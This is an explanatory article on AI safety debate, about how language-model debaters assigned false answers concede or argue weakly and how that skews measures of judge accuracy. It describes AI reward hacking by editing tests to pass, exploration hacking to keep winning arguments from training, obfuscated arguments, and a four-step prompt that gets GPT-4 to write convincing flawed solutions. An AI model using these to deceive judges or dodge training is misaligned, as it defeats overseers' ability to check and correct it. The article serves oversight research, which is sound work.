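# Prompted and trained debaters in AI safety debate, and the problem of arguing an assigned false answer

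## What debate is, and why experiments assign a model the wrong answer

AI safety debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, reads the arguments and decides between them. The method comes from *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei of OpenAI.

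Debate is meant to address a problem with feedback. Developers make language models useful partly by having people or other models rate their outputs, then training the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. When the raters are human, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) lists some tasks where that is hard: checking a solution to a graduate-level physics problem takes expertise, evaluating a literature review takes a lot of time, and finding certain bugs in code takes careful reasoning. A rater who misses the errors rewards answers that merely sound right. Similarly, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that AI systems in slightly misconfigured training environments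 already often edit software tests to always pass, without solving the actual problem. Scalable oversight is the search for training methods that still work in such cases.

Debate is one way to help a judge who may not be able to spot the flaw in an expert's argument. A second expert can spot the flaw and has a reason to point it out.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues describe debate as a zero-sum training game, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. Two agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to some limit, and a human picks the winner under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The model trains by self-play, which means it plays against a copy of itself and learns from the results, as the Go program AlphaZero did. After training, nobody has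 to run the debate, because the agent's opening answer is what the user wanted.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which the judge leans towards because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of dispute to a point that the judge can settle alone, without hearing a full comparison of beaches, prices and weather.

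Debate depends on what the proposal calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, the hope is that both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a state in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone). The proposal treats whether the claim holds in a given setting as an empirical question.

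The theoretical support for debate is a theorem about ideal players. It replaces the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows only moderately with the size of the question *q*. Alone, *H* can answer the problems in the class P. If one debater, Alice, may offer a piece of evidence *x* for *H* to check, the pair can answer any question of the form "is there an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) accepts?", which is the larger class NP. If the other debater, Bob, may reply with *y*, the formula becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), so Alice wins only if she has an opening that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another quantifier. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in any competitive game of polynomial length.

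Even a judge this weak can settle a debate about how many primes there are up to some enormous number *x*. Alice states that total and the number of primes up to *x*/2, which gives a count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of those counts is false too, and Bob names that half. Alice splits it again, Bob names a half again, and eventually they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. The judge needs only some addition and subtraction and one primality check. But if Bob names a half that Alice counted correctly, the judge will not catch her false total.

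Section 4.2 of the proposal is titled "No one is forced to lie". The debaters choose what to argue for, and both may defend the same answer, so neither debater has the job of fooling the human. The proposal considers this an advantage because nobody knows in advance what that job would involve, and because developers avoid training a model explicitly to deceive. False answers should appear only where a debater has learned that it can win with one.

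The paper's one experiment did force a player to lie. It used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Two agents saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels the agents revealed. One agent claimed the true digit and the other a false one. The judge recognised 59.4% of the digits from six pixels picked at random. When the agents picked the six pixels, the honest agent won on 88.9% of the images. Irving and colleagues fixed the roles because, if an honest agent can beat any liar, an agent trained to play optimally would become honest.

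The word "any" is important there, and the MNIST liar was nearly strong enough to justify it. It was a search program that ran 10,000 simulated continuations before each move, with full access to the judge. The experimenters also played a debate for each of the nine false digits for every image, and credited the liar with a win if even one of them succeeded.

The proposal describes a planned game in which two people debate whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and a judge decides. It recommends assigning the sides at random, because both people might otherwise be inclined to be honest. Machine debaters were not expected to have that inclination. However, researchers later ran the debates with language models that had been trained to be helpful, honest assistants.

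### The assigned-answer format

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) at New York University developed the format that most later experiments use. Each question has two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and each debater is assigned one to defend. The debaters can read the text that the question is about, but the judge sees only the short passages they choose to quote. Michael and colleagues list the assignment of answers first among their departures from the 2018 proposal. They wanted to guarantee that one debater would argue for the truth and the other against it. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the same line of work, Bowman (2023) compared the arrangement to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect.

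The questions usually come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset whose passages average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Writers read a whole passage and wrote questions with four options each. Some annotators then had 45 seconds to answer each question and could see the passage for 40 of those seconds, while others had no time limit. The questions that most of the timed annotators got wrong form the HARD subset, about half of the dataset. The untimed annotators also marked the most tempting wrong option, called the best "distractor".

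Debate researchers keep the right answer and the best distractor from each four-option question and discard the other two. They mostly use old science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, because a human judge is unlikely to know the plot of an obscure story. Hiding the story from the judge stands in for a real gap in ability. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes this as a proxy for "sandwiching", in which a protocol is meant to raise non-experts to the level of experts. Experimenters can then check the results against the experts' answers.

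In this format, an answer is "wrong" if the dataset labels it wrong, and the labels are good but not perfect. When Michael and colleagues asked their debaters to rate the official answers, the debaters called them totally arguable 10% of the time and incorrect about 3% of the time. The researchers estimated from these ratings that even an ideal judge would score around 92.5%.

### One question, from prompt to verdict

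Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran this format with language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which includes their prompts and several complete debates. One question is who Teena is and what role she plays in the first two chapters of a story. In both answer options, she is the friend and neighbour of a character called Eddie and goes on a hike with him. In option A, the correct one, they prospect, find no trace of radioactivity and enjoy their lunch. In option B, Eddie uses the hike to teach her all about isotopes.

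Two copies of the model get nearly identical prompts. The prompt casts the model as an expert debater, explains the rules, and sets the goal of persuading the judge that its answer is correct. It then gives the question and labels one option as the model's answer and the other as its opponent's. The researchers ask the model to restate its position, but they write the reply for it, saying that it understands and will argue for its assigned option. The story comes after this exchange, so a model assigned the false answer has already "agreed" to defend it before reading the text that contradicts it.

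A debate lasts three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. In each round both debaters write at the same time, so each sees only the opponent's arguments from earlier rounds. Before each argument, the debater writes out reasoning that neither the opponent nor the judge can read. Software compares every quotation with the story and marks it as verified or unverified.

In the first round of the Teena debate, Debater A quotes Eddie insisting that there must be uranium around, and then suggesting, "Let's eat our sandwiches and go back home." Debater B places Eddie and Teena in the hills beyond the college and quotes Eddie's long explanation of how scientists make elements radioactive, so it sounds as if he is teaching her on the hike. In round two, Debater A points out that the explanation comes from a dinner conversation well after the hike, and quotes Teena's mother asking Eddie what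 a radioisotope is. Debater B answers with another piece of Eddie's explanation and calls the hike an educational journey. In the last round, Debater A repeats the point about timing. Debater B has mostly stopped insisting that the lesson took place on the hike, and argues instead that talk of isotopes runs through the whole story and that Teena's role as a learner goes beyond one dinner.

The human judge noticed that the isotope conversation seemed to have happened at dinner and put 85% confidence in option A. Khan and colleagues rightly present the debate as a success, but the transcript can't show why Debater B lost. The story may leave no better defence of option B, or a debater trained on thousands of debates might have found one, or at least picked quotations that were harder to place in time.

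### How the experiments keep score

Judge accuracy is the share of questions the judge gets right. Researchers usually measure it in self-play, where two copies of the same model debate each other, so that neither debater is more skilful. Random guessing would score 50%. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, human judges reached 88% with debate, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. Language-model judges reached 76% with debate and 48% without it.

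The usual baseline for debate is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer with no opponent, while the judge typically questions it. The assigned answer is wrong half of the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a rater faces one unreliable expert. In the study by Khan and colleagues, human judges of consultancies scored 78%, ten points below judges of debates. That comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of debate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found debate ahead of assigned consultancy on every task they tried, but they add that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant's answer is assigned at random.

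Best-of-N is a cheap way to make a model more persuasive. The model writes N versions of an argument, a scoring model estimates which one would most sway the judge, and only that one enters the debate. To compare debaters of different strength, researchers borrow the Elo rating from chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should beat the second with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)),

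so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, each pair debates every question twice, with the sides swapped. Khan and colleagues also fitted one rating for each model on the correct side and another on the false side. The difference between them is the model's truth advantage: how much more persuasive it is when it has the truth to defend.

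### Prompted and trained debaters

The debaters in the Teena transcript were prompted debaters. They debated because they were instructed to, with no change to their weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Best-of-N doesn't change the weights either, since it only selects among responses the model already produces. A trained debater is a model whose weights have changed through practice at winning debates. In the version Bowman describes, if a judge ends up 75% confident in answer A, the debater for A gets a small positive reward and its opponent gets a small negative one. Over many debates, this strengthens whatever persuades the judge, whether the debater is defending the true answer or the false one.

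The 2018 proposal is about trained debaters. Kenton and colleagues point out that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once the debaters have converged in training, but their own experiments used prompted models as a proxy. A few groups have since trained debaters. Arnesen and colleagues trained a small open model to argue for assigned QuALITY answers, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a much more capable model in a format without assigned sides. Others, including Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, have used prompted models without assigning them sides.

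Researchers still use prompted debaters on assigned sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) assigned one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a true statement about a scientific or technological development and another copy a false one. They also required each copy to keep to a line of reasoning that fitted its side. They worried that models tuned to be truthful might otherwise drift towards arguing the same position in different words.

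Other researchers have raised the same concern about their own results. Khan and colleagues caution that RLHF inclines models toward honesty, and that debate might work less well with deceptive models. Michael and colleagues, who mainly used human debaters, acknowledge that their accuracy may be high partly because dishonest debaters made mistakes or gave up too easily. A model can also concede or refuse to argue for its assigned answer.

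Judge accuracy is hard to interpret if the model on the false side isn't really trying. Suppose that model gives away that its answer is false in 40 debates out of 100, and the judge guesses at random in the other 60. The judge would be right 70% of the time on average, without anyone having refuted a false argument. Accuracy could also understate how well debate can work, because prompted models don't argue the true side especially well either. When human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues picked the wrong answer after a debate, the most common cause was a weak argument from the correct debater, usually a poor choice of quotations. Training might fix that faster than it improves arguments for false answers.

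## Theory: how unequal effort or ability changes the verdict

The 2018 theorem assumes that both sides play optimally, so Alice's opening has to survive every reply Bob could make. An experiment tests her opening only against the reply Bob actually makes. If Bob is a language model making little effort to defend an answer it thinks is wrong, a verdict for Alice shows that her opening survived one weak reply, but not whether it would survive the best one.

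Irving and colleagues knew that real systems would never play optimally, and wrote that "what matters is approximately optimal play". They hoped that near-optimal debaters would sometimes miss arguments but wouldn't set out to mislead, though they admitted this was far from a solid argument. They also worried that during training, two agents might learn to be honest and then forget how to point out lies, because neither tells any. If one started lying again, it might then win for a while.

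Their proposal also needs debaters of roughly equal strength, since a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob can't refute. Self-play gives both debaters the same weights, but that doesn't guarantee equal effort when experimenters assign the sides. A model trained to be honest may argue as well as it can for the right answer and feebly for the wrong one.

### What an honest debater needs to be able to do

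The 2018 theorem also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which leaves open whether liars have an advantage when computing power is limited. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) sets a stricter standard. Suppose Alice argues that the answer to a question is yes and Bob argues that it is no. If the answer is yes, an honest Alice must win with probability above one half against every possible Bob, including one with unlimited computing time. If the answer is no, an honest Bob must do the same against every possible Alice. The honest debater must do this in polynomial time, and the judge may call on human judgement only a few times, ideally a fixed number however long the task. Debate is "doubly efficient" when both the honest debater and the judge can meet these limits.

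In one debate protocol, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Extra computing power gives a liar little help here, because a lying Alice must include a mistake, which Bob can find by redoing the steps, and a lying Bob must name a step that the judge will find correct.

Another version allows for disagreement among people. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice leaves a study out of a review on caffeine and learning because of a flaw in its methods. She must state the probability that a person would agree about the flaw, say 3/4. If Bob objects, human raters look at that one study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 3/4.

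Doubly-efficient debate requires a complete written argument that people could check if they had the time. It also requires debaters who can predict human judgements accurately. Where nobody can write the argument out in full, a liar may be able to exploit what the researcher Beth Barnes described in 2020 as obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a number that is the product of two huge primes. Alice falsely claims that the number is prime. She divides the range below it into intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can use a quick test to find that the number isn't prime, so Bob knows that one of her claims is false. To say which one, he would have to factor the number, and no known method does that in a practical amount of time. He therefore can't refute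 Alice, even though they are equally able and both are trying hard.

Their solution is to have Bob give a probability for each of Alice's claims instead of finding the flaw. Alice then has to pick one claim and say whether his probability is too high or too low. If she has hidden a single false claim among *q* claims and can't locate it, Bob can give each claim a 1/*q* chance of being false, and she can't easily show that he is wrong. Bob needs only somewhat more computing power than Alice. However, an honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the individual claims don't overturn the conclusion.

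Brown-Cohen and colleagues also calculate how close to optimal the players must be. They analyse a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds as well as possible. For their theorem to guarantee that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly, each player's payoff must fall short of its best by at most about 1% of the payoff that an honest Alice can count on. Debate might still work with players further from optimal, but the theorem doesn't cover them. For training, they recommend several updates to Bob for every update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent close to his best.

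The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a stronger guarantee, because honesty is the best policy whatever the opponent does (a dominant strategy). Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of the papers in a field support some conclusion, when no more than half do. Then she is misreporting at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from those she says are supportive, his chance of finding a false claim is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4. He can repeat the debate until he has very probably caught her. If Alice instead claims a bare majority of 50 papers out of 99, Bob wins by pointing out that a single error would overturn her conclusion.

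In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, for each lying Alice, Bob has a strategy that beats her, but the right strategy can depend on how she lies. A Bob who has only faced half-hearted liars might therefore lack the strategy he needs against a determined one. Even where honesty is dominant, an experiment that pits an honest debater against a weak liar tests only the easiest opponents the theorem covers.

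In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI research agent honest. The first of their four main claims is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, so that neither debater could do much better with a different policy. They think the main threat to this claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain winning strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, in order to hide it from humans. One check they suggest is to freeze one debater, Alice, and keep training the other, Bob, against her. If her reward hardly drops, she probably wasn't holding back. They say nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably. A prompted debater that argues weakly for a false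 answer also leaves winning arguments unused, even if it has no plan to influence its training.

### Separate ratings for the correct and the false side

The Elo formula shows what happens to judge accuracy when training improves one side more than the other. When two copies of a model debate, and its ratings are *E*ᶜ for the correct side and *E*ᶠ for the false side, the copy on the correct side should win with probability

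1 / (1 + 10^(−(*E*ᶜ − *E*ᶠ)/400)),

and this is also the judge's accuracy. Only the truth advantage, *E*ᶜ − *E*ᶠ, affects the result. The ratings in this table are invented.

| | Correct side | False side | Truth advantage | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 0 | 200 | 76% |
| Training adds 50 to the correct side, 150 to the false side | 250 | 150 | 100 | 64% |
| Training adds 150 to the correct side, 50 to the false side | 350 | 50 | 300 | 85% |
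| Training adds 100 to both sides | 300 | 100 | 200 | 76% |

In all three cases the trained model has gained 100 points on average, and by the same formula it would win about 60% of its debates against its untrained self. A developer who looked only at win rates would see nearly the same progress whether the judge's accuracy had risen by nine percentage points or fallen by twelve.

Applying the formula to self-play is an approximation, because Khan and colleagues fitted their ratings to debates between different models, then measured accuracy in debates between copies of the same model on a separate set of questions. A single rating for each side also hides differences between questions. If the truth advantage were 400 points on half of the questions and zero on the other half, the average would still be 200, but the judge would be correct about 70% of the time instead of 76%.

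Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used the same formula but gave each model one rating as a debater and another as a judge. On one set of questions, models with greater general capability were better judges, but their debates were no harder to judge correctly. This would happen if greater capability helped debaters equally whether they argued for the correct or the false answer. The paper lists as limitations that it assumes both debaters "faithfully engage" in the debate, and that models may be better at arguing for some positions regardless of which are true.

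### Taking concessions out of the score

Concessions are a cruder kind of unequal effort, and simple arithmetic can remove them. Suppose, in another invented case, that a judge is right in 80% of debates. The debater on the false side concedes in 25% of them, and the judge is always right when that happens. If *a* is the judge's accuracy in the other debates, then

0.80 = 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × *a*,

so *a* is 0.55/0.75, or about 73%.

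That 73% isn't a forecast of the judge's accuracy against a trained debater. Models may concede mostly where the false answer is hardest to defend. If so, the judge would have been right in most of those debates anyway, and its overall accuracy would have been between 73% and 80% if the models had never conceded. Dropping the conceded debates would then discard evidence that lies are hard to defend. But a debater that never concedes may still be arguing well below its ability, and counting concessions won't detect that. The judge may also miss some concessions. If it were right in only 90% of the conceded debates, its accuracy in the rest would be about 77% rather than 73%.

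### Accuracy, lead over consultancy, and trend

Studies of prompted debaters report judge accuracy, how much higher it is with debate than with consultancy, and how it changes as debaters improve. Weak arguments for false answers can distort each of these measures differently.

Weak liars raise the measured accuracy of debate and weak honest debaters lower it, so the net error depends on which side has more room to improve.

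The effect on debate's lead over consultancy is less straightforward, because a half-hearted consultant raises consultancy's score too. Suppose a judge believes a truthful consultant 90% of the time and sees through a half-hearted false one 70% of the time. Consultancy then scores 80%, and suppose debate scores 85%. If training makes the false consultant more persuasive, so that the judge sees through it only 40% of the time, consultancy drops to 65%. If debate drops to 75%, its lead doubles from five points to ten, even though it has lost ten points of accuracy. If debate drops to 67%, its lead shrinks to two points. These numbers are invented too, but there is some reason to expect the lead to grow, since only a debate has an opponent who can expose a better lie. Debate experiments are supposed to test whether that opponent succeeds.

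Khan and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why their judges did worse as consultants became more persuasive. RLHF had left the models good at arguing for correct answers and poor at arguing for false ones, so selecting for persuasiveness may have helped consultants arguing for false answers more.

The trend in prompted studies could overstate or understate how much accuracy rises with debater skill. Accuracy may rise in these studies because honesty training holds back the false side even in the strongest models. Rewarding a model for winning could remove that restraint, and the trend might then flatten or reverse. It could also steepen if the correct side gains more from practice. Engels and colleagues used their trends to estimate how well a chain of models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one, could supervise a much stronger model. At a gap of 400 points in general ability,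 they put the chance of success at 51.7% for debate and at most 13.5% for each of the three other oversight games they studied. The estimate for debate depends on stronger debaters being no better at misleading the judge.

### The agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, think judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school maths problems, it chose the correct one over 90% of the time. Judge accuracy under OpenTrust would therefore be above 90%, even though the judge isn't supervising anything and would also believe a lie.

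They propose measuring how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. The judge hears the model argue for the true answer and gives that answer a probability *p*ₜ. In a separate run, the judge hears the model argue for the false answer and gives the false answer a probability *p*ᶠ. The agent score difference is

log *p*ₜ − log *p*ᶠ.

If the judge believes the truthful model with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, their log scores differ by about 0.29. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, since they come from separate runs. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the difference is zero, as it should be. If the scores were rewards in training, the difference would show how strongly training pushed the model towards honesty.

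Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer this measure partly because it allows fairer comparisons between protocols. To measure consultancy's accuracy, researchers must decide how often the consultant lies. If they assign its answer at random, debate may do better only because the judge always hears both sides, whereas in consultancy the judge hears only the wrong side half the time. If the consultant chooses its answer, the result depends on how honest current models are. The agent score difference avoids this choice because it compares the model's score when it lies with its score when it tells the truth. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a later study with human participants, cites this criticism of assigned consultancy and uses open consultancy as its starting point.

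Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested their measure on 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models, some with a calculator, as debaters and consultants. To avoid infinite values, they replaced the logarithms with a formula equal to twice the gap between *p*ₜ and *p*ᶠ. The gap was 0.68 to 0.71 for debate and 0.14 to 0.18 for consultancy. They suspect that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate, because the gap was 0.61 when the judge only read one argument. But the gap was 0.62 when the judge heard no arguments. Debate's advantage over no help is therefore much smaller than its advantage over consultancy, and 100 easy problems are weak evidence for it.

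The agent score difference doesn't solve the problem of models arguing half-heartedly for false answers. When two copies of a model write their arguments simultaneously, the judge sees the same debate whichever copy the researchers are scoring. Then *p*ᶠ is 1 − *p*ₜ, so the agent score difference carries the same information as the judge's score. In other protocols, it still depends on how well the model lies when told to, which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues name as a key limitation. They prompt debaters to argue as well as they possibly can, "as otherwise the entire experiment will be invalidated". If a trained liar could raise the judge's belief from 0.6 to 0.75 in the earlier example, the agent score difference would fall from 0.29 to 0.06.

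## How prompted models argue for answers they think are wrong

While developing their prompts, Khan and colleagues found that models acting as debaters or consultants often conceded when assigned a false answer, even when the prompt told them not to. They conceded far less often when assigned a true one. The researchers attribute this difference to RLHF's emphasis on honesty.

### Concessions in debates about stories

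Khan and colleagues reduced concessions partly through their choice of questions. A story of about 7,000 tokens contains many passages that can make the best distractor look right, so a debater on the false side can quote selectively without inventing much. MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, has no such material. A debater defending a false answer to a maths question has to write a solution with a mistake in it. The models often conceded or pointed out their own mistake, and Khan and colleagues were unable to fix this with new prompts.

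They also kept only the QuALITY HARD questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous. The remaining false answers look plausible to someone who has skimmed the story but wrong to someone who has read it. A judge who can't see the story is in much the same position as someone who has skimmed it, so these are reasonable questions for testing debate. But the filter leaves out questions on which careful readers disagree, where a good liar might do best. The choice of dataset also leaves out questions whose false answers are hard to argue for, where prompted models tend to concede. High judge accuracy on QuALITY is therefore weak evidence of how well judges would do on either kind of question.

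The wording of the prompt mattered too. Khan and colleagues wrote a reply in the model's name agreeing to defend its assigned answer, and this noticeably reduced concessions by Claude 2.1. Consultants had to repeat their assigned answer in their private reasoning and state that it was important not to concede. These fixes were fragile. One small rewording of the consultant's prompt led to concessions on an extra 3% of all questions, and some changes that worked on Claude models failed on GPT models. Khan and colleagues report how concessions changed between prompts but not how many remained in the final debates, so readers can't adjust the final scores for them.

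Debaters conceded more often when they rewrote their drafts after criticism from a second model, because the critic could make demands that no defender of a false answer could meet. The researchers allowed the debater to ignore any criticism that would damage its case, and told the critic to help it keep arguing. Claude 2.1 still occasionally refused on ethical grounds to rewrite an argument, and the researchers then used its first draft.

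In another trial, Khan and colleagues gave the debater assigned the false answer its own prompt, with tips on how to deceive. Judge accuracy rose, usually because the debater admitted that it was defending the wrong answer. They went back to giving both sides the same prompt, and chose between prompts by Elo rating. Conceding loses the debate, so it lowers a debater's rating even though it raises the judge's accuracy.

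The models did argue in earnest for at least some false answers. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the false answer. Often the consultant had quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that would disprove it. In a separate test, the researchers removed the quotation tool, leaving only free argument, and judge accuracy fell. They attributed the drop to the false side being able to lie more easily, which wouldn't have helped a model that always gave up.

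### Algebra questions, where conceding was the default

A small project in 2024 returned to MMLU, using its questions on abstract algebra. GPT-4 conceded by default, even when the prompt told it to stick to its assigned answer. The project then broke the job into four steps:

1. Answer the question as well as you can.
2. Look at this incorrect answer and list the mistakes that could lead to it.
3. Pick one of those mistakes and describe in detail what must have gone wrong.
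4. Write out a complete solution that contains the mistake, as a confident student would.

This removed almost all of the concessions.

The second step tells the model that the answer is wrong. Khan and colleagues had found that telling a model this made it more likely to concede. The results may differ because the model treats reconstructing a student's error as an ordinary teaching exercise, but treats persuading a judge of something false as lying. GPT-4 could evidently write a false solution without revealing that it was false, so inability doesn't fully explain its earlier concessions.

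A solution without a concession can still be unconvincing, and the project didn't show that the new arguments would fool a judge. In the project's earlier debates, GPT-4 as judge always picked the right answer. GPT-3.5 was erratic. Changing "think about" to "think thoroughly through" in its instructions cut its score from seven out of eight to two. The four-step prompt also requires someone to know which answer is wrong, so it could help in an experiment but not in supervising a model on questions nobody can answer.

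### Four reasons for a weak argument

A model's argument for a false answer can fail to persuade the judge for several reasons. The model may refuse the task, perhaps because its developers trained it not to write misinformation. It may accept the task but argue half-heartedly, because honesty training makes it favour the answer it believes. It may try hard but lack skill at deception, such as knowing which facts to leave out and how to respond when an opponent notices the omission. Or there may be no good argument for the false answer, however skilled and determined the model is.

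The truth advantage that researchers measure combines all four. Debate can rely only on the part that comes from false answers lacking good arguments, because training a model to win could remove the rest.

Refusals are the easiest to separate, because researchers can find them by reading the transcripts. To isolate the effect of honesty training, they could run the same debates with a "helpful-only" version of the model, which is trained to follow instructions but not trained to refuse requests or be honest. Khan and colleagues expected such models to debate better on exam questions. If the helpful-only version did better on the false side and no better on the correct side, honesty training probably weakened the original model's arguments for false answers. To measure the effect of lack of skill, researchers could train the model to win debates and see how much the false side improved. Any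 truth advantage left after that training would be the best available estimate of how much harder it is to defend a false answer, though a model better at defending false answers might shrink it further.

Researchers can also separate a model's beliefs from the merits of an answer without training anything. They need questions on which two models disagree, and both models must defend both answers before the same judge. Take an invented example. Model 1 believes answer A, and its rating is 150 points higher when it defends A than when it defends B. Model 2 believes answer B, but it also does better with A, by 50 points. Let *q* be how much easier A is to defend, and let *b* be the bonus a model gets from defending what it believes. Then

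*q* + *b* = 150 and *q* − *b* = 50,

so *q* is 100 and *b* is 50. If A is the correct answer, 100 points of Model 1's advantage come from the answer and 50 come from believing it. The bonus covers both reluctance to lie and lack of skill at lying, since a model that believes its answer needs to do neither. The calculation assumes that the bonus is the same size for both models, so a real test would need many questions and several pairs of models.

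### Debaters arguing against their own beliefs

A debater assigned a false answer is lying only if it believes the answer is false. Earlier debate experiments hadn't checked what their debaters believed, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. A debater that sincerely believed a wrong answer might defend it as well as its opponent defended the right one, so the researchers measured their models' beliefs before any debate began.

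Carro and colleagues started with 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. In one, a scientist learns that the military will probably use an invention for mass destruction, and the model must say whether the scientist should keep working on it. The four debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered each question five times, and the researchers took its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer. On the remaining 145, each model nearly always repeated its answer. Consistency is only a rough sign of belief, and the researchers list their method of measuring beliefs among the study's weaknesses.

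Every pair of models debated every question, with each model defending each position. The debates lasted three rounds, and the debaters were prompted not to concede. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, judged the debates. When both sides wrote at the same time, the overall Elo ratings were 111 for o3, 13 for Claude Sonnet 4, −35 for GPT-4o and −88 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Carro and colleagues also fitted separate ratings for arguments that matched a model's beliefs and those that went against them. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed.

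The paper plots these gaps but doesn't state their size in the text. In a second set of debates, where one side spoke after the other, the gap was fairly small for o3, the strongest model, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the two weakest. It was much larger for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 was almost as persuasive as o3 when both argued for their beliefs, but was much less persuasive than o3 when both argued against them. The gap therefore didn't consistently grow or shrink with a model's general skill.

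Part of the gap probably arises because some positions are harder to defend than others. In one scenario, the question is whether a judge should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go. A model that has to defend taking the bribe is arguing against its beliefs, but it also has the weaker case. Having each model defend both positions makes the comparison between models fair, but one position can still be easier to defend.

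The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may also have shared the debaters' beliefs. When both sides wrote at the same time, it judged each question 24 times, with different debaters and in both orders, and on average it chose the same position 84.5% of the time. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's own beliefs played a substantial part. The debaters also seem to have agreed often with each other. For example, the models consistently chose obeying the law when it conflicted with keeping a promise. In the extreme case where all four debaters believed the position the judge favoured on every question, that position's 84.5% win rate would produce a gap of about 295 Elo points even if the models argued both sides equally well.

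#### Lower persuasiveness, higher quality

Carro and colleagues then paired arguments that matched a model's beliefs with arguments by the same model, on the same question, that went against them. GPT-5-chat chose the better of each pair without knowing which was which. It preferred the arguments against the model's beliefs for relevance, clarity and use of evidence. All three preferences had p-values below 0.0001, but Carro and colleagues don't give their size in the text. With 1,740 pairs (four models, 145 questions and three arguments for each side), a preference of only about 55% to 45% would reach that p-value. The arguments against a model's beliefs were also slightly more aggressive. GPT-5-chat chose them as attacking the opponent less in only 46.4% of pairs.

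The models won less often when they made the arguments that GPT-5-chat rated more highly. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes people more mental effort than telling the truth and often leads them to tell longer, more elaborate stories, which may look like better arguments. They add that this may not apply to AI systems.

A simpler explanation is that the two judges had different tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to decide which position was right, and usually chose the same one whoever defended it. GPT-5-chat had to rate the writing. A model could therefore write a clear, well-supported case for taking a bribe and still lose. If that is what happened, the models made a full effort when arguing against their beliefs and lost because the judge was hard to persuade. But GPT-5-chat's ratings may not capture what makes an argument persuasive, and no people took part in either evaluation.

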